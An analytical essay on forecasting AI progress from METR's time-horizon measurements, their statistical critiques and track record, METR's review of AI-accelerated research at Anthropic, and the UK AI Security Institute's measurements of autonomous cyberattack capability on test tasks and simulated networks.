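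METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the revised suite that last eight hours or more, so it often has to guess how long the longest tasks take people. Kwa reports a colleague's worry that a systematic error in those guesses could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. METR now warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable.

Most of these alternatives leave Opus 4.6's horizon inside METR's published interval, and Barry still regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. But several of the alternatives lower the horizon, so their effects would not simply cancel out if METR adopted them together.

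### Whether each doubling means the same amount of progress

METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as large a step as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on all 228 tasks and 26 models. In their simpler version, the formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log t)

where α is the model's ability and f converts human time to difficulty. METR's method in effect sets f(log t) equal to log t. Nguyen and Fithian let f be any smooth curve that never falls, the same one for every model, and let the data settle its shape.

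The curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for models than shorter ones. A small gain in ability can therefore lengthen a model's horizon from a few minutes to many. In a hypothetical case, ability grows at a rate that normally doubles the horizon every seven months. Going from 2 minutes to 30 requires 3.9 doublings, which would normally take about 27 months. If difficulty rises only a fifth as fast in that range, the same increase takes between five and six months, even though the models are improving no faster.

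To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curves to some families of tasks and predicted results on the others. Their estimates did better than the straight-line version's on all twelve measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same results.

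Nguyen and Fithian also plotted α, the ability score, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, it matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. So METR's graph may be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong. This is more reassuring about the trend so far than about extending it. A forecast of when models will reach a one-month horizon depends on the assumption that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate for tasks longer than any in the suite, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why it should.

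Human time is a much poorer guide to difficulty for some other kinds of work. Kwa's note reports horizons that are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models have poor vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price ought to reflect working hours, and Kwa doesn't know why it didn't predict success.

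The horizon also depends on which people are timed. On METR's internal programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to a day's work by a newcomer than by someone who knows the project.

Errors in human times can also change the slope. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from the same year on their own tasks. The repair times were annotators' guesses, which were too low, particularly for the easiest repairs. This made weak models' horizons look too short and later growth look too fast.

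### Four curves through the same points

Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, asked whether the second stage needs a straight line. He combined the two stages into one statistical model, allowed tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty, and tried four shapes for the growth of ability. The four shapes scored about equally well on a standard estimate of how well each would predict left-out results, but they gave different forecasts for the 50% horizon.

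| Shape of growth | Doubling time | One-month horizon (95% range) | 125-year horizon (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | constant | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | shrinking | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | free to shrink or grow | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
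| Saturating | growing until progress stops | almost never | almost never |

A month here means about 167 working hours, and Moss took the 125-year figure from a published forecast of when AI could automate coding. Three of the shapes reach a one-month horizon within a year of each other, but the quadratic reaches a 125-year horizon over two and a half years before the straight line does. The fourth shape almost never reaches 125 years. Moss also thinks his ranges are too narrow, because he treated the human task times as exact.

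An author of the METR paper replied that its data go back to 2019, whereas Moss had used only the revised suite. He thought some of the shapes would probably fit the older models badly, and expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit best. Moss refitted everything with the older models included, and the four shapes still scored about the same. He also found a visible kink about where the newer data begin, which no single smooth curve fits well.

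METR says it doesn't use an S-shaped trend because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because the early part of an S-curve looks so much like an exponential that tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons not to publish a ceiling, but the second also means the data can't rule out one far above current time horizons.

Moss and METR disagreed more about 80% horizons. Moss calculated them in two ways, for tasks of average difficulty and for random tasks. For what was apparently Claude Opus 4.5, he got about 110 minutes the first way and about 5 minutes the second. METR's figure was 42 minutes. Moss's two results differ because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time on the easier half of the one-hour tasks and 50% of the time on the harder half. It would succeed about 91% of the time on a task midway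 between them in difficulty, but only about 75% of the time on a random one-hour task.

Moss first claimed that METR's figure described tasks of average difficulty and so overstated what models can do. The METR author replied that the standard fit uses every attempt on tasks of a given length, both easy and hard, so it comes closer to the figure for a randomly chosen task. Moss withdrew the claim but doubted that METR's number matches either definition. A statistician who works with METR agreed that random tasks are the right standard, but his own model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspected that Moss's horizons were so short because Moss had mixed tasks that people had completed with tasks whose lengths were guesses, which makes bad guesses look like differences in difficulty. These three competent analyses of nearly the same data give estimates that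 differ by more than a factor of ten for how long a task a leading model can do reliably.

### Why success might fall with length

Ord proposed a reason for the fall in success rates. Suppose a model has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

p = 2^(−t/h)

which is the formula for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. A long task might behave this way if it consisted of many small subtasks and failure at any of them ruined the whole. A model with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The idea also explains why METR found nearly the same doubling time for 80% horizons (204 days) as for 50% horizons (207), since halving the failure rate doubles both.

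Ord's formula has one adjustable number per model, while METR's has two, so only Ord's predicts a fixed ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons. The 80% horizon should always be 0.322 (log 0.8 / log 0.5) times the 50% horizon. The table compares this prediction with METR's figures, in minutes, and includes a later version of the theory in which the failure rate declines during a task.

| Model and suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | 80% horizon if it declines (k = 0.6) | METR's 80% horizon |
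|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original suite | 59 | 19 | 9 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 289 | 93 | 44 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, revised suite | 320 | 103 | 48 | 42 |

The constant rate did well on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data when Ord wrote. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite, it predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. Part of the gap could come from METR's method, because careless failures on short tasks flatten the fitted curve and shorten the 80% horizon. Some of Barry's alternative curves doubled that horizon for recent models. Doubling 27 gives 54, still far below 93. On the revised suite, the prediction is 103 minutes and the measurement is 42, which doubles to 84, not very far from the prediction. These results cover only one model and have wide error bars, so they can't settle whether the constant rate holds.

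Hamilton (2026) produced better evidence by fitting a more general formula to many models:

p = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the length scale and k controls how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1, as in Ord's version, and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model he tested, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For people, it was about 0.37. Newer models had lower failure rates overall, but their k was no closer to the human value.

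Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), accepted this and no longer assumed a constant hazard rate. He was still puzzled by Opus 4.5. He had expected its k to be closer to the human value because its 50% horizon was long and its 80% horizon modest, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other models.

METR's data don't show whether a model becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task, because they record whether an attempt succeeded and not when it went wrong. Ord noticed in his first essay that a group of people with different constant failure rates would together seem to have a falling one, because the weakest drop out early and leave the longer tasks to the strongest. Tasks could produce the same effect if some are easy for their length and others are nearly impossible. GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others, which suggests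 that many are like this. In that case, a k below 1 would partly reflect the mix of tasks METR chose, and not only how failure rates change during a task.

Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later reasoning model. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. o1 did so in only 2, though the comparison is imperfect because its failures came on harder tasks. If later models increasingly notice a mistake and try something else, then modelling a task as a chain of subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole task, leaves out part of what has improved.

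Hamilton's formula fit better than METR's S-curve for seven of the fourteen language models he compared and worse for the other seven, so statistical fit gives no reason to prefer either. But Ord notes that Hamilton's formula gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's formula because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but he considers any estimate of the 99% horizon deeply uncertain. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than METR has in total.

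### When the trend should bend

Even a correct theory of why success falls with task length would not explain why horizons double every few months. In Ord's theory, horizons double when the failure rate halves, but the theory doesn't explain why the failure rate keeps halving. Kwa and colleagues list several things that could change the trend. More training on multi-step work and the automation of AI research would probably speed it up, while limits on compute could slow it down. The fitted line includes none of these factors, so it can't be used to predict when any of them will affect the trend.

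The choice greatly affects long forecasts. Kwa points to one published model of AI timelines that assumes each doubling may be easier than the last. Changing the one parameter that sets how much easier moves the model's date for the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating that parameter.

One attempt at a deeper explanation adds training data to Ord's account of subtasks. On this account, human time is a rough count of the separate challenges in a task, and the failure rate reflects the share of possible subtasks that a model hasn't learned to handle. Training on relevant examples reduces that share. If developers have increased such data exponentially, and each tenfold increase cuts the failure rate by the same factor, then horizons grow exponentially. Horizon follows a power law in data, much as cost follows one in production under Wright's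 law.

The power law would give a forecaster a reason to expect the trend in horizons to bend. Suppose, using invented numbers, that relevant data grow tenfold a year and horizons grow fourfold, which is a doubling every six months. The horizon is then proportional to the data raised to the power 0.6. If data growth slowed to fourfold a year, horizons would grow by a factor of 2.3 a year, and the doubling time would lengthen to about ten months. A forecaster who knew the power law could predict this change as soon as data growth slowed, while one who tracked only release dates would need results from several new models to notice it.

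Nobody has fitted this hypothesis to data yet. It is hard to tell how much of a developer's data is relevant to a given task, particularly now that models learn from practice exercises as well as collected text. The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain why models do better when they have longer to reason, since extra reasoning adds no training data. Testing it would require developers' figures for training data, METR's time horizons, and a forecast of the next change in slope made before it happens.

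## How time-horizon forecasts fared in 2025 and 2026

By late 2026, METR's measurements of new models showed that time horizons had grown much faster than its trend since 2019 predicted. Steeper trends came closer, but METR had fitted them to data that already included most of the growth they seemed to predict.

### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. If horizons double every T days, the forecast for Opus 4.6 is

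60 minutes × 2^(346/T)

| Doubling time | Models behind the fit | Forecast for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to April 2025 | 3.2 hours |
| 131 days | 2023 to November 2025 | 6.2 hours |
| 89 days | 2024 to November 2025 | 15 hours |

METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The forecast from the 207-day trend was just over a quarter of the measured value and fell below that interval, while the other two forecasts fell within it.

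Only the 207-day trend comes close to an advance prediction, because the last model used to fit it came out about ten months before Opus 4.6. METR published the other two doubling times in January 2026, about a week before Opus 4.6. A fairer test of those two starts from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model METR had measured by then, with a horizon of 320 minutes. Over the two and a half months between the models, the three doubling times give horizons of about 7, 8 and 9.5 hours for Opus 4.6. All three are within the confidence interval for its measured horizon, so we can't tell from this one result which trend was right.

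METR's original 2025 report mentioned, with little confidence, that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months. This was based on only six data points. At that rate, Opus 4.6 would have a time horizon of between 5 and 14 hours. This forecast turned out to be better than the one based on six years of data, but nothing in the data available at the time showed which to trust.

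METR also changed its measurements in January. The revision increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon from 137 minutes to about three and a half hours. Growth from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 looks like a doubling every 76 days when calculated from GPT-5's original score, but every 100 days or slightly more when calculated from the revised one. The acceleration suggested by the original score therefore came partly from the new tasks.

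Errors in the human times seem to have little effect on the slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, though the horizons changed much more. For example, METR averages only people's successful attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are if many people fail. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The author could not test one possible bias in the slope. If the people who timed the hardest tasks were also the most skilled, METR's times for those tasks are too short relative to the rest, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

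### Forecasts that were too fast

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, reviewed his expectations in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had seen reasonably strong arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress in 2025, especially on programming tasks that a computer can check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. He thought this increase might produce an eight-hour horizon by August, which would have required a doubling about every two months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February. GPT-5, released in August, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

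Greenblatt estimated that time horizons had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and about every 210 days historically. He concluded that progress had sped up somewhat, without any very large jumps. But at that rate, the best model's horizon would have been only about six hours when Opus 4.6 came out, so his estimate soon looked too slow.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in 2025, included a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, read it as giving an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, which the commenter called strong evidence against the curve. At the end of the year, Opus 4.5 was at 42 minutes on METR's revised suite, so the curve was almost six times too high. According to *The Real World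 vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026. The forecast was therefore only a few months early, but the horizon was growing so quickly that this short delay produced a large error.

### Cotra's forecast and her correction

Cotra made her forecast on 14 January 2026. At the time, Opus 4.5 could do tasks of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for the possibility that growth had sped up and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40.

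She abandoned this forecast on 5 March, after Opus 4.6's result. The forecast could still have proved right, since 12 hours was only half her median. But only three weeks after she made it, Anthropic had released a model that covered most of the distance to her 20th percentile, with almost eleven months to go. She considered the 12-hour figure too noisy to rely on alone, so she also looked at the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that were estimated to take people longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

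Cotra also doubted whether the measure would keep its meaning for much longer tasks. People can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among several workers, because each step depends on the one before, but they can divide a month-long project and nearly always divide one that takes years. If very long projects were collections of shorter ones, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep a project of any size moving, with some copies planning and others carrying out the pieces. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. But it is a reason to expect the trend line to bend upwards at long horizons, and she based it on how work is organised rather than on fitting a curve.

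### METR's update of November 2026

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The new suite includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

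This result tests the January trends better than Opus 4.6 did, because METR had fitted them before any of this growth occurred. OpenAI began releasing Astra about seven months after Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours, doubling times of 207, 131 and 89 days give about 24, 36 and 62 hours after seven months. If a working week is 40 hours, the 131-day trend was closest. The comparison is rough, because the tasks had changed again and "about a working week" is imprecise.

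Forty hours was also the top of Cotra's central range in January. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, 40 hours in September would become about 85 hours by the end of December. Her first median was therefore too low, and she may have overcorrected slightly.

The update also covers tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, and the models did much worse on these. METR had them design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by these weaknesses.

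One likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure. A program can test a piece of code thousands of times a day, but the value of a new research direction may take months to become clear. Epoch AI had earlier found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on harder-to-check tasks might not have sped up in the same way. The forecast of a 3.6-month doubling time applies to the kind of task on METR's chart. Even if accurate, it would not have shown that a model able to do a week of programming could not yet design a useful evaluation.

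### The change of slope at Anthropic

Two weeks earlier, METR had reported a change in a different trend, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

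Outsiders could hardly have seen this from released models. Public scores alone suggest one jump, at Claude Mythos, and a roughly unchanged rate of progress otherwise, according to the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 by including newer, unreleased models.

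The size of the change also depends on what METR compares. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that a trend through all developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. If the starting rate was unusually low, a return to normal would look like an acceleration. Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's public speed-up came from catching up with the leaders. By the figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen only 17% faster than Epoch's, at 16.4 points a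 year since August 2025 compared with 14 a year from late 2024.

Anyone with the scores could estimate how much the trend line had bent, but to find out why, METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They examined training compute, headcount, the efficiency of training methods, spending on AI agents and documents about research that AI had done on its own, and they held about fifteen interviews. From the compute records, they could rule out one obvious explanation, that training compute had started growing faster.

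METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Its best guess is about 80%, which it calls very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times as fast. METR adds that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to the same newsletter post, so this time his forecast was too low.

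Staff opinion was a poor guide to the size of the effect. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company equally. For example, if half of a project's time goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster and the other half on waiting for experiments to finish, the project still takes 54% of its original time, which makes it only about 1.8 times as fast.

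Readers cannot check the attribution because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR saw that evidence but reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to say exactly how much, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

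The uncertainty matters because Anthropic uses such estimates to judge its own risks. In August it wrote in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

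### Rising inputs as a rival explanation

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of the gain came from AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute their explanation, because a developer can also hire more researchers, buy more data or run more experiments.

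A hypothetical example shows why a forecaster can't tell from the slope which of the two explanations is correct. Suppose that progress is proportional to the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. One developer employs 1.5 times as many researchers as before, and AI makes each of them 1.3 times as productive. Another employs 1.3 times as many, and AI makes each of them 1.5 times as productive. Both now progress 1.95 times as fast, so their curves are identical. If both lost the use of their AI agents, the first would fall back to 1.5 times its old rate and the second to 1.3 times. A forecaster would need to know which case applied to predict the effect of restricting AI research agents.

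The two explanations could both be largely right about the same spending. Economists would count the money Anthropic spends on running AI agents as a research input, but that money also pays for AI's help to the researchers. Data in which inputs and AI use rose at different times would help to separate the explanations, much as wartime production helped economists separate the effect of experience from that of time. For now, most of the figures that might help are redacted in METR's report.

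### How models do on real work at OpenAI and Google

Naam mainly objects that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in actual research. He estimates the 80% horizons of the newest models using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch index, then compares these estimates with data on how models perform on employees' own tasks. He finds that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The estimates from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

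Those multiples imply benchmark horizons of roughly six and nine hours, which are extrapolations. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. The tasks at OpenAI are 15 times shorter than that, and those at Google are 27 times shorter.

Two OpenAI posts support his figure. *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. A November post with the same title gives success rates for March and October. The last two rows of the table are rough calculations from those rates, made by drawing METR's type of S-curve through the middle of each range.

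| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon for October matches Naam's estimate, although he used more of the data and adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible requests. He also argues that this horizon is growing far more slowly than forecasts assumed. The table supports this, since at the rate shown the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. But the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The two rates differ because agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattens the curve and limits the rise in the 80% horizon. Each curve is also based on only two points, and the 80% figures are extrapolated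 to tasks much shorter than those in the table. Naam is right about the level of the 80% horizon, but his conclusion about growth depends heavily on choosing 80%. Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't be used to measure growth.

Part of the gap depends on whose time the estimates count. METR warns that its contractors probably take longer than an expert with the relevant background would. Naam accepts that the difference could be as much as tenfold. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a tenfold correction would reduce his 33-fold gap to about 3-fold, and the gap at Google from 41-fold to about 4-fold. With the 5- to 18-fold difference that METR found on its own code, the models' real horizons would be between two and eight times shorter than the benchmark implies.

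Messier work could account for much of the remainder. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR post that introduced the trend, already called the connection between these gains and real-world impact unclear. At OpenAI, success rates also vary widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

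Success rates on real work are also biased, because employees decide what to delegate. In a hypothetical case, a researcher first gives an agent only easy two-hour jobs, and it succeeds at 60% of them. The next model can do 80% of the easy jobs and 40% of the hard ones. If the researcher now delegates equal numbers of both, the success rate stays at 60% even though the new model is better. According to iXBT, OpenAI warns that its figures may reflect such changes in the mix of tasks. METR avoids this problem by giving successive models the same tasks, but it has to keep writing longer ones.

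## Forecasting a dangerous capability: the UK AI Security Institute's cyber measurements

Carrying out cyberattacks is probably the easiest to forecast of the dangerous capabilities that worry governments. A program can check whether a model has broken into a test system, and developers already train models heavily on programming, which uses many of the same skills. If black-box extrapolation works for any dangerous capability, it should work for this one. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body founded in 2023 to test leading models, has estimated the pace of progress several times. It was right that cyber capability would keep growing fast, but progress soon outpaced its estimates.

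### How AISI measures cyber horizons

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes a method much like METR's. The tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a self-contained test system and retrieve hidden text. Experts made timed attempts at over a third of the tasks, and AISI uses expert estimates of the time for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

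AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. The limit makes old and new models comparable, and it makes the strongest models fail often enough for AISI to calculate their horizons. A horizon marks where success drops off, so AISI can't calculate one for a model that rarely fails.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Over six months, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 27 minutes at the first rate and about 39 minutes at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. AISI said in May that it could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

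The Institute also could not say precisely how far above the trends Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Even within the token limit, Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time.

AISI checked whether the February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check measures only how well the existing points agree with one another, so it could not have shown that the next two models would be so far off the trend line.

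Lyptus Research, an independent group, used METR's method on 291 cyber tasks with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the group found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Two different task suites therefore showed a doubling time of several months, which had shortened in both.

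### The effect of the token limit

The limit of 2.5 million tokens hid some of the progress. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from around the beginning of July 2026, compares horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. Raising the limit increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the fitted trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

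AISI did not convert this into a new doubling time. A trend 60% steeper than the 4.7-month estimate would mean a doubling time of 2.9 months. This is only a rough figure, because the February estimate covers a longer period and leaves out the newest models.

AISI can explain part of the effect. On both its own tasks and METR's, the number of tokens an agent needs scales between t^0.7 and t, where t is the time a human needs for the task. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that would show a better model's advantage. By this formula, twenty times the budget should be enough for tasks 20 to 70 times as long. The horizons rose only six- or sevenfold, presumably because agents also fail for reasons other than running out of tokens.

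This explains something about the test but not how the models find weaknesses. A forecaster can still use it to tell in which direction a capped estimate will be wrong. Treating the 2-hour horizon as the full ability of the best models would give an estimate 2.8 doublings too low, which is 13 months of progress at the February rate.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

Capture-the-flag tasks test skills one at a time, whereas a real attack strings many steps together across a network. AISI therefore built simulated networks, called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small company's network, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, finishing in 3 of 10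 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts a few weeks later. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to complete. Forecasters usually plot capability against model release dates, and such a chart cannot show improvement within one model.

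Finishing rates on long attacks can rise suddenly, like other all-or-nothing scores. If all 32 steps are equally hard and one failure ends the attempt, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 98.4% raises the finishing rate from 3% to 60%. The average number of steps completed starts rising much earlier than the finishing rate, so it gives more warning. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps was a sign that a complete attack might come soon.

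### A failed prediction about Zero Energy

AISI next spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra had been released about three months before the report.

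No one could have predicted success on Zero Energy from earlier results on it, because OpenAI's models went from complete failure to complete success in one generation. AISI had other evidence, but *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, from the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro, reports that cyber capabilities still advanced faster in 2026 than the institute forecast, even though it kept raising its forecasts throughout the year.

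If the errors were random, some of the forecasts would have been too fast. They were all too slow, which suggests that the method is at fault, perhaps because it assumes a constant doubling time. But it isn't safe to assume instead that each doubling will be quicker than the last. *AI 2027* made that assumption about METR's time horizons and predicted longer ones than were measured.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that in December AISI wrote that there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration would slow down. AISI may well be right, but, as with METR's horizons, past results can't rule out a slowdown.

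### How much warning a trend gives

If a capability doubles every T months, the time left before it reaches a threshold is

T × log₂(threshold / current level)

An error in T therefore causes a proportional error in the warning time. The second column of the table is for a threshold eight times the current level, or three doublings away. The third column shows how far below the threshold a model would be six months before reaching it.

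| Doubling time | Time to an eightfold increase | Distance from the threshold six months before |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 24 months | a factor of 1.7 |
| 4.7 months | 14 months | a factor of 2.4 |
| 2.9 months (the rough figure above) | 9 months | a factor of 4.1 |

Someone who relied on the November 2025 estimate would have expected two years of warning, but at the February rate would have had only 14 months. In a product plan, this error is often harmless or even welcome, because a company could launch a programming tool sooner than it expected. But a hospital that planned to replace its vulnerable computers over those two years would be exposed for the last ten months. In June 2026 the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's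 *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

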